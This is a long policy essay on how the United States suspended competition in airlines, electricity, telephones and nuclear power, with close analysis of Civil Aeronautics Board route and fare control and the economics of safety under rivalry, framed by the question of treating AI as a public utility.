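# Regimes that limited market competition for safety or reliability, and what they suggest about AI

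## What suspending competition means, and how four American industries did it

For much of the twentieth century, the United States restricted competition in airlines, electricity, telephone service and civilian nuclear power. Public officials decided which airlines, electric utilities and telephone companies could operate and what they could charge. In nuclear energy, the federal government went further and owned the production plants and the fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Officials defended these regimes partly on grounds of safety or reliability, and later gave most of them up.

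That history bears on whether safety policy must accept rivalry between firms, or whether rivalry is a product of law that legislators can change. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived this question. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as foreseeing a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water. American governments have often limited who may compete with a utility.

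The U.S. Congress found it easier to change what airlines competed on than to stop them from competing. Its *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) barred airlines from carrying passengers between states without a federal certificate, and forty years later Congress removed most of that control. Both changes came by ordinary statute, so law could plainly alter the rivalry between airlines, but it never ended it. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes airlines that could not cut fares and competed for passengers with extra flights and newer planes instead.

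### Economic regulation and safety regulation

A *suspension of competition* is a legal regime that bars or limits entry, price rivalry or both in an industry that could otherwise have rival firms. That last condition is hard to apply to a *natural monopoly*, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more, because banning rivals there may only remove competition that would not have lasted. In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, the lawyer Tyler McNish traces the concept of natural monopoly to the late nineteenth century, when it served to explain why railroads, telecommunications and electric power did not behave as the economics of the day predicted. Entry into the airline industry was fairly cheap in the 1930s and many small carriers existed, so the law did keep rivals out. Whether it did so in electricity is more arguable, and the answer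 may differ between a power station and the wires that run from it. McNish recommends judging each asset or service separately, rather than the whole firm.

*Economic regulation* is public control of which firms may enter a market, what they may charge and whom they must serve. *Safety regulation* sets public standards for how firms build, operate and maintain equipment, however many firms there are. The economist Robert Litan makes nearly the same distinction in *Regulation*, separating entry and price controls from "social" regulation, the rules on how any business carries out its activities. In *Competition enforcement and regulatory alternatives*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, treats economic regulation as a state-directed departure from free-market mechanisms, a description that does not fit an airworthiness inspection.

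The line between safety and economic regulation blurs. Litan notes that governments still license doctors and nuclear plants because bad ones could do great or irreparable harm, so these licences control entry for safety reasons. A classification on the legal reference site FindLaw counts minimum quality standards as economic regulation. A practical way to tell the two apart is by the grounds for refusal. Anyone who meets the standard gets a safety licence, but a regulator can refuse an economic licence to a safe firm because the market already has enough firms.

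Congress put both tests into one sentence in 1938. An airline had to be "fit, willing, and able" to fly the route properly, and the regulator had to find that "the public convenience and necessity" required the service. A licence of this kind is called a *certificate of public convenience and necessity*. The U.S. Congress's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* kept the fitness test but changed the other, so that a domestic service had to be "consistent with" public convenience and necessity rather than "required by" it. According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, applicants no longer had to demonstrate a public need.

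Aviation shows that safety regulation can outlast economic regulation. The 1938 statute covered the two in separate titles. In 1958 Congress moved safety to a new agency, today's Federal Aviation Administration, and left economic regulation with the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. In 1978 Congress called for "maximum reliance on competitive market forces" in the same list of aims that made safety "the highest priority in air commerce". The safety rules stayed. Borenstein and Rose report little evidence that economic and safety regulation had interacted much.

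### The instruments, from mildest to most severe

Governments have used five main instruments to suspend competition. The order below is rough, since most regimes combined two or more.

An *antitrust exemption* is a statute that permits agreements between competitors that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. It need not force any firm to join an agreement, and firms that stay out aren't bound by it. New firms can still enter the market, and members still compete on everything the agreement leaves out. In aviation, the regulator, the CAB, could grant this immunity and also controlled prices and entry. Carriers had to file pooling agreements with it for approval. Navasarkian (2022), in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*, recounts that a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy, which held hearings in 1975, wanted Congress to curb both the CAB's ability to "confer antitrust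 immunity" and its control of prices and entry.

Entry licensing keeps new firms out but leaves existing ones free, in principle, to compete on price, quality and everything else. It can also stop firms from leaving. Under the 1938 statute, an airline could not abandon a certified route until the regulator had held a hearing and found that doing so was consistent with the public interest.

Price control suspends competition only if it includes a floor. A maximum price limits what a monopolist can charge but leaves rivals free to charge less. Borenstein and Rose point out that Congress worried in 1934 about airlines charging too much, while the 1938 statute gave the regulator power over minimum, maximum and actual fares. With the floor in place, airlines could still compete on service, and Congress expressly barred certificate conditions that restricted a carrier's right to change its schedules,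 equipment or accommodations. Airlines came to compete on seat spacing, meals and the appearance of flight attendants.

An *exclusive franchise* is a legal right to be the only supplier in a territory, usually joined to a duty to serve everyone there. Customers may still be able to use another fuel, and voters may prefer a different owner. Samuel Insull, a utility magnate who had trained under Thomas Edison, wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted". According to Phenomenal World (2026), he accepted state regulation to prevent cities from taking over the utility companies. A sort of competition over who would hold the monopoly therefore survived.

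State ownership leaves the least competition. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. The Commission also owned all the material, including any that private laboratories lawfully made. Private firms could still do research, and could run the government's plants under contract. They did not always have to compete for these contracts, because the Commission could award them without advertising if it certified that defence and security made this necessary.

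### The four regimes side by side

Each regime was based on its own idea of why competition would be harmful. *Destructive competition* is rivalry said to keep prices below cost until firms fail or cut quality and safety. *Network integrity* is the claim that a telephone system works reliably only if one company controls all of it.

| Industry | Years | Instrument | Stated reason | What stayed competitive | How it ended |
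|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 1938–1978 | Entry licensing, price control | Destructive competition | Flights, aircraft, service | Congress freed entry and fares |
| Electricity | From the 1900s | Exclusive franchise, price control | Natural monopoly | Other fuels; ownership of the franchise | Some states opened generation from the 1990s |
| Telephones (Bell System) | 1910s–1984 | Near-exclusive territories, price control | Network integrity | Very little | Antitrust settlement broke up the company |
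| Civilian nuclear power | 1946–1954 | State ownership | Control of a dangerous material | Research, operating contracts | Congress admitted licensed private firms |

Parts of these regimes outlasted their end dates. The CAB's powers shrank over some years before it closed on 31 December 1984. The government kept title to the nuclear material in privately owned, licensed reactors until a 1964 law, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Many states still give electric utilities an exclusive territory. Litan found that local telephone companies were still under price control in every state well after the Bell break-up.

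Safety was one of several motives, and its weight varied a great deal. In the 1938 statute, Congress told the regulator to "assure the highest degree of safety" in air transportation, but it also repeatedly named the needs of commerce, the Postal Service and national defence. It put "destructive competitive practices" in a different clause from safety, next to reasonable charges and unjust discrimination, and did not argue there that fare wars cause crashes. The statute's list of aims also includes competition, "to the extent necessary" for sound development.

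Congress explicitly made "the common defense and security" the paramount objective of atomic energy law in 1946 and again in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The 1946 statute also addressed accidents by requiring the Atomic Energy Commission to recall material from any user who failed to observe its safety standards, but legislators created the state monopoly mainly because of the bomb. Despite creating that monopoly, the 1946 statute also listed strengthening "free competition in private enterprise" among its aims.

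Electricity regulation had little to do with accidents. According to Phenomenal World, investor protection was a major concern when federal control began in 1935, because large holding companies had shifted risk onto small investors and gone bankrupt in the Depression. Sitaraman's long list of the purposes of utility law includes reliable service, universal access, an integrated system and the prevention of destructive competition, but not the prevention of injury to the public. Because reliability and safety are different goals, evidence about blackouts cannot simply be treated as evidence about crashes or meltdowns.

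### How to judge such a regime

The right baseline for judging a suspension of competition is safety regulation alone. This comparison measures the extra safety that limits on entry and price add once safety standards are in place. A comparison with no regulation would greatly overstate the benefit of those limits by crediting them with every improvement that came from inspectors, pilot licences and design standards.

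The 1938 statute happened to create a comparison of roughly this kind. Congress required certificates for "air transportation", which meant carrying mail, or carrying passengers or goods across state or national borders. The statute's safety aim also covered "air commerce", a wider term that included any flight that might endanger interstate traffic. An airline flying passengers only within California could therefore be subject to federal safety rules without needing federal permission to compete. Borenstein and Rose describe how economists used such airlines to study fares and empty seats. The same method would work for accidents if the numbers were large enough to be meaningful.

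A regime's effect can also differ from the stated reason for it. In Borenstein and Rose's account, the airline industry "succeeded in establishing a system of protective economic regulation" in 1938. Regulators then shifted their attention from restraining market power to making sure that airlines earned enough, and no new national scheduled passenger airline entered the market for forty years. This history doesn't settle whether the regulation improved safety, because the motive for a rule, whether self-interest or sincere concern for safety, doesn't determine whether it prevents crashes.

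Technical progress is the harder problem, since it would have come anyway. Advocates of airline deregulation often pointed out that revenue per passenger mile, a measure of the average fare, fell by 2.0 percent a year after inflation between 1978 and 1988. Borenstein and Rose found that it had fallen by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. Traffic had also grown faster under regulation, at 7.6 percent a year compared with 6.1 percent after deregulation.

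Accident rates can mislead in just the same way. With invented figures:

- Officials control entry and fares, and accidents fall from 10 to 5 per million flights in ten years.
- Officials free entry and fares, and accidents fall from 5 to 2.5 per million flights in the next ten.

The accident rate halved both before and after the change, so defenders of control and supporters of deregulation can each cite a halving. Neither halving shows that the policy of the time made flying safer, because better engines and radar could have produced both. Control may even have made flying less safe. If safety rules alone would have brought the rate down to 4 accidents per million flights by the tenth year, control was adding one accident per million flights by then, even though the rate fell every year.

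So the judgement depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and such estimates can be fragile. Borenstein and Rose compared actual fares with a cost-based formula that the CAB had used just before deregulation and that the Department of Transportation still updates. Fares in 2011 were about 26 percent below the formula, which suggested that passengers gained around $31 billion that year. But the CAB had designed the formula for planes 55 percent full, and by 2011 planes were 83 percent full. If 80 percent of a flight's costs stay the same however many people board, adjusting for fuller planes alone lowers the formula fare by 27 percent and turns the gain into a slight loss. That adjustment probably goes too far. Controlled fares had encouraged airlines to fly half-empty planes, so deregulation itself caused some of the increase in passengers per plane, and adjusting for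 the whole increase removes part of deregulation's effect on fares.

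## The argument that competition makes an industry unsafe

Anyone who wants to limit competition for safety has to explain why safety rules are not enough. Critics of deregulation offered an explanation in the 1980s. John Nance argued in *Blind Trust* (1986) that competitive pressure was pushing airlines to save money in ways that could make flying more dangerous. Donald Alexander reports that Brock Adams, a former Secretary of Transportation, blamed a rise in trucking accidents on the 1980 law that deregulated truckers' rates and routes.

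Spelled out in full, the argument has seven steps:

1. Safety costs money now.
2. Buyers cannot see how safe a firm is until it has an accident.
3. A firm can therefore gain on its rivals by cutting safety.
4. A firm close to bankruptcy cares less about future accidents, because it may not be around to pay for them.
5. Inspectors cannot catch the cuts.
6. Limits on entry or price rivalry raise profits.
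7. Firms spend those profits on safety.

Someone could accept steps 1 to 5, and so agree that rivalry does harm, but still doubt that protected firms would be any safer.

### Safety as a quality that buyers cannot see

An airline pays for pilot training and aircraft upkeep every month, while crashes are rare and random. The transport economist Ian Savage notes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that even a very careless airline may go several years without a visible rise in its crash rate. Lower spending doesn't always mean less safety, though. Moses and Savage (1990) point out in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that the newest twin-engine jets needed much less maintenance than earlier models. Regulated airlines may also have kept more mechanics and maintenance bases than they needed.

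Savage writes an airline's expected safety cost per flight as

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S) × D

Here S is the probability that the flight ends without a crash, e(S) is what the airline spends on prevention, and D is what a crash would cost the airline itself. Each further gain in safety costs more than the one before. At low levels of S, an extra dollar of prevention saves the airline more than a dollar in expected crash costs, so the airline spends it out of self-interest. It stops when the next dollar would save only a dollar. Spending more loses money unless passengers pay extra for a safer flight, and they won't if they can't tell which airline is safer. In the extreme case, every airline ends up at this minimum level of safety.

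So competition can push safety down only to a minimum level, which rises with D. Liability law raises D, as do passengers who avoid an airline after a crash, while bankruptcy lowers it.

Passengers can learn very little about how safe an airline is. Crashes are too rare to rank the major airlines, and Savage says that even safety professionals don't know how far a given amount of training or maintenance reduces the risk. Airlines also consider it unseemly to advertise a better crash record than their competitors', and doing so might scare people off flying altogether. But passengers can recognise a notoriously bad airline, and some may take a very low fare as a warning. The problem is also smaller when the buyer is an expert. Rose (1991) observes in *Fear of Flying?* that airlines know a great deal about the aircraft they buy. Hidden quality is therefore a weaker argument for limiting competition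 between aircraft makers.

Estimates of what a crash costs the airline vary widely. In work that Rose reviews, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied 13 fatal accidents between 1978 and 1985. They found that the airlines lost an average of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months, or more than $100 million each in 1990 dollars. That would be a serious penalty, but the estimate is barely statistically significant. Share prices suggest a much smaller penalty. Across 62 accidents from 1962 to 1985, the airline's market value fell by about $12 million on the first trading day.

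Borenstein and Zimmerman found that airlines lost virtually no passengers after accidents between 1960 and 1977, when the Civil Aeronautics Board still controlled fares and routes. Accidents may have driven away more passengers once airlines had to compete, but 13 accidents is a small sample.

Insurance is also a weak check. Moses and Savage say that insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record rather than the individual airline's. Insurers do seem to react after a crash, and Rose cites an estimate that an airline at fault pays extra liability premiums over the next five years totaling about 90 percent of one year's premium. But insurance also covers most of the direct cost of the crash, which weakens the incentive to prevent it.

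A deeper problem with the claim that rivalry causes the cuts is that a monopolist also saves money by cutting safety when its customers cannot see it. Firms are tempted to cut safety because nobody can see the cut. Rivalry adds pressure on the careful firm, which has higher costs than a careless competitor and cannot charge more to cover them.

### Bankruptcy and inspection

A company's owners can lose only what they have invested in it. If a crash would bankrupt an airline, other people bear any damage beyond that point, and the owners have little reason to spend money on preventing it. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that lower profits were associated with higher accident rates among 35 American airlines, though not clearly among the largest. But Moses and Savage note that another carrier usually buys an airline in financial trouble, and that an accident would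 lower the price, which gives owners who hope to sell a reason to stay careful.

The claim about inspectors needs some care, because it could mean that they are unable to find the cuts or merely that there are too few of them. Moses and Savage treat safety as the result of three things:

S = f(E, B, C)

E stands for firms' economic incentives, B for surveillance by government, and C for shared infrastructure such as runways and air traffic control. Deregulation changes E. If the government fails to adjust B and C in response, safety may suffer, but Moses and Savage blame that part of the loss on the government rather than on competition.

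Something like this happened in American aviation, where the number of federal inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. The Federal Aviation Administration admitted that it left routine inspection "mostly" undone while it was issuing certificates to new airlines. Its staff had been shrinking since the early 1970s, so deregulation didn't start the decline. In 1984 the agency began a series of major audits that led to large fines for several well-known airlines, so inspectors could evidently find violations when they had time to look.

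Inspectors have more trouble with cuts that break no rule. Nance argued that an airline's head of maintenance finds it hard to resist budget cuts because nobody can say how much risk a particular cut adds. Inspectors have the same difficulty when arguing for a precaution that the rules don't specify.

### Whether protection pays for safety

Keeping rivals out should raise profits, other things equal, but a regulator that controls prices can also hold them too low or make firms keep services that lose money. *Deregulation and Safety* (Savage, 2003) describes how American railroads suffered from both. The Interstate Commerce Commission, their federal regulator, stopped them from negotiating prices with individual customers and made them run branch lines that had lost most of their traffic. Trucks, barges and pipelines took much of their business. Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry,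 went bankrupt. Railroads put off spending on track, and derailments caused by broken rails rose sharply from the mid-1960s.

Congress loosened the controls in 1976 and 1980. The railroads' finances recovered, and their spending on track rose considerably from 1982. By the early 2000s the rate of accidents caused by track defects was a quarter of its 1978 peak. This is decent evidence that firms with more money spend more on safety, although here the money came from deregulation. But government track inspections also increased from 1978, which weakens the evidence. The railroads credited their better finances for the drop in accidents, the regulator credited its inspectors, and Savage finds the two explanations hard to separate statistically.

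A defender of protection from competition could fairly reply that the railroads never had much of it, since other kinds of transport could take their freight. A firm that expects to keep its customers for decades has more reason to look after its reputation than one that can take their money and leave. Savage says many people feared such "fly-by-night" operators when Congress deregulated trucking and airlines.

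Still, nothing forces a protected firm to spend its profits on safety. Shareholders can take them as dividends, and unions can bargain for them as wages. Airlines under the CAB spent much of the money on better service to attract passengers. Some of that spending probably made flying safer, since it went partly to newer planes, which tend to have better safety technology.

### Two carriers and a maintenance bill

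An example with invented figures shows how these incentives interact. Two carriers, A and B, each decide whether to pay for a maintenance programme that passengers cannot see.

- The programme costs $10 million a year.
- It lowers a carrier's chance of a crash that year from 3 percent to 1 percent.
- A crash costs the carrier $200 million. It costs everyone together, including the carrier, $1 billion.

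The programme is worth having because it costs $10 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm. But only $4 million of that harm would fall on the carrier, so the carrier gains $6 million by skipping the programme.

Under free rivalry, a carrier that skips alone does even better. Say it gives up $2 million in lower fares and wins passengers worth $4 million in profit from its rival, for a total gain of $8 million. If both skip, they compete on fares until the whole saving has gone to passengers. Yearly profits after expected crash costs, in millions of dollars, are then:

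| | B maintains | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A maintains | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A loses 1, B earns 11 |
| A skips | A earns 11, B loses 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

A and B each earn more by skipping, whatever the other does. So both skip, and each makes $3 million, the same as if both had been careful. For each carrier, passengers save $6 million in fares, while passengers and bystanders bear an extra $16 million in expected harm.

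Now suppose the law requires the programme, inspectors have a 25 percent chance each year of catching a carrier that skips it, and the fine is $40 million. The expected fine is $10 million, which is more than the $8 million a carrier could gain by skipping. Both carriers therefore follow the programme, even though the government hasn't limited entry or fares. But if the chance of detection falls in proportion to the actual drop in inspectors per airline, from 4 to 1.5, a carrier that skips the programme has only about a 9 percent chance of being caught. The expected fine is then $3.75 million, which is less than the possible gain, so skipping is profitable again.

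Finally, suppose the government bars new carriers and fixes fares high enough to add $15 million to each carrier's yearly profit. A careful carrier then earns $18 million and a careless one $24 million. The gain from skipping falls from $8 million to $6 million because neither carrier can undercut the other. Without inspection, both still skip, so the extra profit alone does not make them careful.

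Higher profit can encourage maintenance if a carrier stands to lose that profit after a crash. If a crash also costs the carrier its licence, worth ten years of profit, or $180 million, the expected cost of skipping maintenance rises by $3.6 million a year. Adding the $3.75 million expected fine under weak inspection brings the total to $7.35 million, enough for both carriers to do the maintenance. Under free rivalry, ten years of profit would be only $30 million, so the risk of losing the licence would add just $0.6 million a year.

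A standard alone is enough when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the most a firm can gain by breaking the rule. Rose likewise lists the cost of compliance, the probability of detection and the penalty as the three influences on whether firms comply. With detection at 9 percent, the fine in the example would have to exceed about $85 million. A carrier that earns $3 million a year may be unable to pay that, and the part it cannot pay doesn't deter it. The case for an entry limit is strongest in this situation, but passengers still pay an extra $15 million per carrier every year, and hiring more inspectors could easily be cheaper.

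### Kahn's conditions for destructive competition

The example assumed thin profits. Normally they shouldn't last, because when firms lose money some leave, capacity shrinks and prices recover. Destructive competition, which Congress named as a danger in the 1938 airline statute, occurs when this correction fails. Alfred Kahn, an economist who chaired the CAB in 1977 and 1978, gave two main conditions for it in *The Economics of Regulation* (1971): fixed costs are a large share of total costs, and the industry has long, recurring periods of excess capacity.

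A firm with high fixed costs will keep selling at any price that covers its running costs, since shutting down wouldn't recover what it has already spent on equipment. If the equipment also lasts for decades and has no other use, prices can stay below full cost for years, and putting off repairs is one of the few ways left to save cash.

Railroad track fits this description well. Planes and trucks fit it less well, because their owners can move them to another route or sell them. In *A Grateful Response and Supplement*, Kahn (2008) recalled that his book had described the "absurdity" of government-imposed cartels, particularly in trucking. Dempsey (2008), by contrast, argues that airlines inevitably produce excess capacity.

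Opponents of airline deregulation had pointed out that airlines kept adding capacity despite poor returns. Kahn (1988), in *Surprises of Airline Deregulation*, used this as evidence against them. He wrote that the public's main worry about destructive competition is that an industry will be unable to finance the capacity it needs and that service will get worse. Airlines that kept expanding could clearly finance it. This answers the worry about capacity well, but not the worry about safety, because an airline can borrow money for new planes and still cut spending on mechanics.

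### Three different arguments for intervention

Some arguments for limiting competition sound similar but need different evidence. The natural monopoly argument, for example, is about cost. It doesn't depend on anybody cutting corners, and a regulator may want a single electric grid even if two would be just as safe.

Harm to third parties doesn't depend on competition either. Moses and Savage give the example of people who live under flight paths. These people don't buy tickets, so even perfectly informed passengers might not protect them, and a monopoly airline could neglect them as easily as a competitive one. In 1969, when railroads were still under full price control, several tank cars ruptured, with disastrous results for people living beside the tracks. Liability and safety standards address this kind of harm directly.

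When a prize goes to whichever firm finishes first, even rich firms may cut corners on safety because they are short of time. Suppose two firms compete for a contract worth $500 million, and a month of safety testing lowers a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 30 percent. Testing then costs the firm $100 million in expected value, however healthy its finances. A price floor would not reduce that loss, and higher profits might just fund a faster race. A rule requiring both firms to test for a month would remove the disadvantage, provided that neither could cheat.

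## Airline routes and fares under the Civil Aeronautics Board

American airlines depended on the mail before they had many passengers. The federal government began hiring private carriers for airmail in 1918, and in 1925 Congress created a bidding system for the contracts. Congress later let the Post Office pay carriers more than it expected to collect in airmail revenue on a route, which turned the contracts into subsidies. Borenstein and Rose write that these subsidies and a twelve-seat plane that Ford introduced in 1926 helped passenger service grow.

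An airline without a mail contract had little chance of surviving, so the awards became a political fight. Under President Herbert Hoover, the Postmaster General encouraged large national firms to coordinate in the bidding. Harris recounts in *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)* that Franklin Roosevelt's Postmaster General then cancelled every contract, on the charge that Hoover's officials had shared them out in a "collusive spoils session". Congress reformed the bidding in 1934 but left three agencies in charge. The Post Office ran the bidding, the Interstate Commerce Commission set the pay for carrying mail, and the Commerce Department handled safety.

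By the mid-1930s there were many small airlines and not much money. A federal commission argued in 1935 that it would be "a piece of folly" to let half a dozen airlines scrape by where traffic could support only one first-class service. Senator Pat McCarran, the main author of the 1938 Act, made a similar point in a speech reproduced in *Revisionism Revised?* (Levine 1981). He said that if the route from Chicago to Salt Lake City could not support a second airline, letting one in would mean that "both lines will fail", and the public would lose its service.

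Limiting competition was also defended on safety grounds, and Bob Matthews, in a companion encyclopedia entry to Harris's, explains the fear that destructive competition would leave airlines without enough profit to "survive and operate safely". But in the remarks on safety that Harris quotes, McCarran blamed "political influences" for undermining the rules and wanted a nonpolitical agency to administer them. That is a reason to have independent inspectors, however many airlines compete.

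The U.S. Congress came closest to making the financial argument in a clause of the 1938 Act. It told the regulator to assure safety and "foster sound economic conditions" in air transportation, but it did not link the two goals.

### The certificate in practice

Congress gave economic control of airlines to a Civil Aeronautics Authority, which Roosevelt reorganised into the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940. An airline that had operated continuously since 14 May 1938 had 120 days to apply for a certificate for its routes. It had only to prove that it had operated continuously, and the regulator then had to grant the certificate unless the service had been "inadequate and inefficient". Sixteen large airlines, known as trunk carriers, began the new regime with this protection.

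A newcomer faced a much harder process, in which it had to apply in public, any interested person could file a protest, and the Board then held a hearing. According to Graham and Kaplan's *Airline Deregulation Is Working*, an airline had to prove that the public needed the added service and that the new competition would not substantially harm the airlines already on the route. Congress had not included the second test in the general clause on new certificates. The Board set this high standard because it thought the public interest required preventing destructive competition.

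The harm test worked against the applicants most useful to passengers. An airline that offered better or cheaper service would take customers from the incumbent, which could then cite that loss as a reason to keep the new airline out.

Established airlines also needed permission to expand. Continental spent eight years trying to get a route between Denver and San Diego and finally sued the Board, according to Navasarkian. In the early 1970s the Board stopped considering applications for new routes. When it did award routes, it often gave profitable ones to airlines in financial trouble and unprofitable ones to airlines that were doing well. This kept weak airlines in business but reduced the reward for running an efficient one.

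Fares were controlled just as thoroughly. Each airline had to publish its fares, charge exactly what it had published and normally give thirty days' notice of any change, so rivals had a month's warning of a price cut. Congress also banned rebates. The Board approved the general fare increases airlines proposed, but it usually rejected discounts as unfair to competitors or to other passengers, even when the cheaper ticket was for worse service.

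Airmail pay supported the whole arrangement. The Board could set a different mail rate for each airline, and Congress told it to consider each airline's "need". Mail pay plus the airline's other revenue had to be enough for an honestly and efficiently managed airline to keep developing. An airline that lost $1 million on passengers could therefore ask for more money to carry the same letters.

The Board could also exempt approved agreements between airlines from antitrust law. Under the Mutual Aid Pact of 1958, airlines compensated any member whose workers went on strike, and by 1970 every trunk carrier except Delta belonged to it. Some airlines apparently earned more during a strike than in normal operation.

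In 1938, Congress separated safety from economic control by creating an Air Safety Board, but the separation did not last. From 1940, the Civil Aeronautics Administration certified planes and pilots and ran air traffic control. The Civil Aeronautics Board, whose officials protected airlines' profits, investigated accidents and, for eighteen years, wrote the safety rules. In the *Federal Aviation Act of 1958*, Congress gave the Board and the new safety Administrator separate statements of policy. Accident investigation moved to the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967.

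One economic condition of holding a certificate probably did affect safety. Airlines had to obey federal labour law, and Congress tied pilots' pay and maximum hours to a 1934 labour ruling. This limited how far airlines could save money by overworking pilots, but Congress could have imposed the same limits without restricting the number of airlines.

### Forty years without a new trunk carrier

While the Board kept new trunk carriers out, mergers reduced the original sixteen to eleven. Passenger traffic grew by 14 to 16 percent a year between 1938 and 1977, so weak demand doesn't explain why there were fewer carriers. According to Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation*, the Board rejected scores of applications from would-be airlines. Bailey, an economist who sat on the Board in its last years and helped to dismantle its controls, thinks it wrongly treated airlines like railroads. A new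 airline can share the sky and publicly controlled airports with existing carriers, whereas a competing railroad must lay its own track.

Individual routes were even more concentrated than the industry as a whole. Of the hundred largest city pairs in 1958, 23 were effectively monopolies, with one airline carrying at least 90 percent of the traffic. Another 57 were effectively duopolies, with two airlines together carrying that much. The three largest airlines on a route carried less than 90 percent of its traffic in only two of the hundred pairs.

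The Board made some exceptions, but it kept them small. In 1944 it began an "experiment" in air service to smaller and more isolated communities, as Eads recounts. It subsidised the local airlines that provided this service and mostly confined them to feeding passengers to the trunks. In 1978 they still carried less than a tenth of the traffic. Airlines without certificates for scheduled routes, the "non-skeds", could sell charters and other irregular flights, but most travellers wanted a regular timetable. Charter airlines carried only 0.6 percent of passenger traffic in 1978. After Congress opened scheduled service, former charter operators such as World and Capitol began competing directly with the trunks.

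The restrictions had odd results in air freight. Federal Express could operate without a certificate only if its planes carried no more than 7,500 pounds, while a Boeing 727 could carry 40,000. In 1975 the company asked to fly five larger aircraft, and the Board refused. On its busiest routes, Federal Express had to send several small jets together.

### Why the profits leaked away

The airline industry went through repeated periods of low profits or losses, and several certificated airlines disappeared, despite protection from competition, high fares and fast-growing demand. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that regulated fares were as much as 50 to 100 percent above what they would have been without regulation.

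Jordan's main explanation was that the Board fixed fares but not each airline's share of the passengers. Airlines therefore competed for passengers through service. The Board could not restrict their schedules. It tried to limit some other services, such as sleeper seats and certain nonstop flights, but it encouraged competition in new aircraft.

Adding flights was the most expensive form of this rivalry. An airline with most of the flights on a route attracted an even larger share of the passengers, because travellers first tried the airline most likely to have a convenient departure. Most passengers on an added flight therefore came from competitors and would have travelled anyway.

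The *load factor* is the share of seats that an airline fills. A flight breaks even at a load factor of

L = C / (F × N)

where C is the cost of the flight, including a normal return on capital, F is the fare and N is the number of seats. A higher fare lowers the load factor at which a flight pays for itself, so a higher fare can pay for emptier planes.

Suppose two airlines serve a route with 1,200 passengers a day, each flying ten times a day with 100-seat planes. A flight costs $3,000, so at a fare of $50 it breaks even with 60 passengers, which is the number each flight carries. The Board then raises the fare to $60 to improve profits, and demand doesn't fall. A flight now breaks even with 50 passengers. Suppose also that each airline's share of passengers is proportional to the square of its number of flights, which gives the larger timetable the advantage just described.

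| Flights by each airline | Passengers per flight | Daily profit of each airline | Passengers one airline would gain by adding a flight alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | $6,000 | 57 |
| 11 | 54.5 | $3,000 | 52 |
| 12 | 50 | $0 | 48 |

With ten flights each, either airline gains by adding an eleventh, because 57 more passengers bring in more than the flight costs. The other airline loses those passengers and adds a flight to win them back. Each then adds a twelfth for the same reason. They stop there because a thirteenth would attract fewer than the 50 passengers needed to cover its cost. Passengers together pay $12,000 a day more than before, all of which pays for the four extra flights.

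The airlines could then show the Board that they were making no excess profit and ask for another fare increase. Critics called this the ratchet effect. By the early 1970s the average load factor had fallen below 50 percent for the first time under the Board's regulation.

In its Domestic Passenger Fare Investigation of 1970 to 1974, the Board tried to stop emptier planes from leading to ever higher fares. The resulting formula set fares by distance, based on costs, a 12 percent return on capital and a load factor of 55 percent, meaning that 55 percent of seats were filled. For a 100-seat flight that cost $3,000, the formula would give a fare of about $54.55, the cost divided among 55 passengers. An airline could no longer justify a higher fare by flying emptier planes. But the formula still gave airlines no way to sell cheaper tickets on fuller planes, and two airlines competing on frequency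 would tend to add flights until their planes were again about 55 percent full.

Some of the money bought things that passengers valued, such as convenient departures and empty seats next to them. But studies that Borenstein and Rose review found that, except on fairly short monopoly routes, planes were emptier than reasonable estimates of the value of travellers' time could justify. Some of the money also went to workers. Estimates based on pay changes after deregulation suggest that the regime raised airline wages by 10 to 15 percent.

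Price control doesn't always lead firms to compete on service. Regulated trucking firms kept excess profits of around 15 percent of revenue. Airlines lost theirs because they could compete on service, which was expensive and which the Board couldn't forbid.

The Board would not let an airline with older, slower planes charge less than its rivals, which pushed airlines to modernise sooner. Any gain in safety from newer planes was therefore partly due to the Board. Jordan doubted that this policy mattered much for the turbine engine, the largest improvement of the period, because turbine planes were both better and cheaper to run. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA), which flew only within California and was outside the Board's control, began turbine service less than eleven months after the first trunk carrier. Jordan thought regulation instead increased demand for costly piston-engined models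 such as the DC-7.

Jordan also roughly estimated the waste. If the trunk airlines filled a quarter more of their seats and kept each jet for 17.5 years instead of 14, they would save about $315 million a year on aircraft, or $1.90 per passenger. About $140 million of that saving comes from keeping planes longer, which someone who valued the regime for its modern fleet could object to.

### The airlines that stayed inside California and Texas

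Borenstein and Rose quote a 1965 article by Michael Levine that compared two busy routes flown with the same type of turboprop, one regulated by the Board and one within California, outside its control. The regulated airlines charged at least $24.65 from Boston to Washington, while PSA charged $11.43 between Los Angeles and San Francisco. William Jordan's 1970 book extended the comparison and estimated that fares on regulated routes in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Board.

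Defenders of regulation offered several explanations for California's lower fares, and Senator Edward Kennedy's staff tested them for his 1975 hearings. By 1974, a 338-mile flight in California cost $18.75, while the 399-mile flight between Boston and Washington cost $41.67. Distance explains little of this difference, since the fare per mile was still 47 percent lower in California. The two routes had similar traffic, at 915,000 and 981,000 passengers. The Federal Aviation Administration found that weather in the East added no cost. The airlines' own trade association could account for only about $6 of the fare difference, which was $20 to $30 on most routes.

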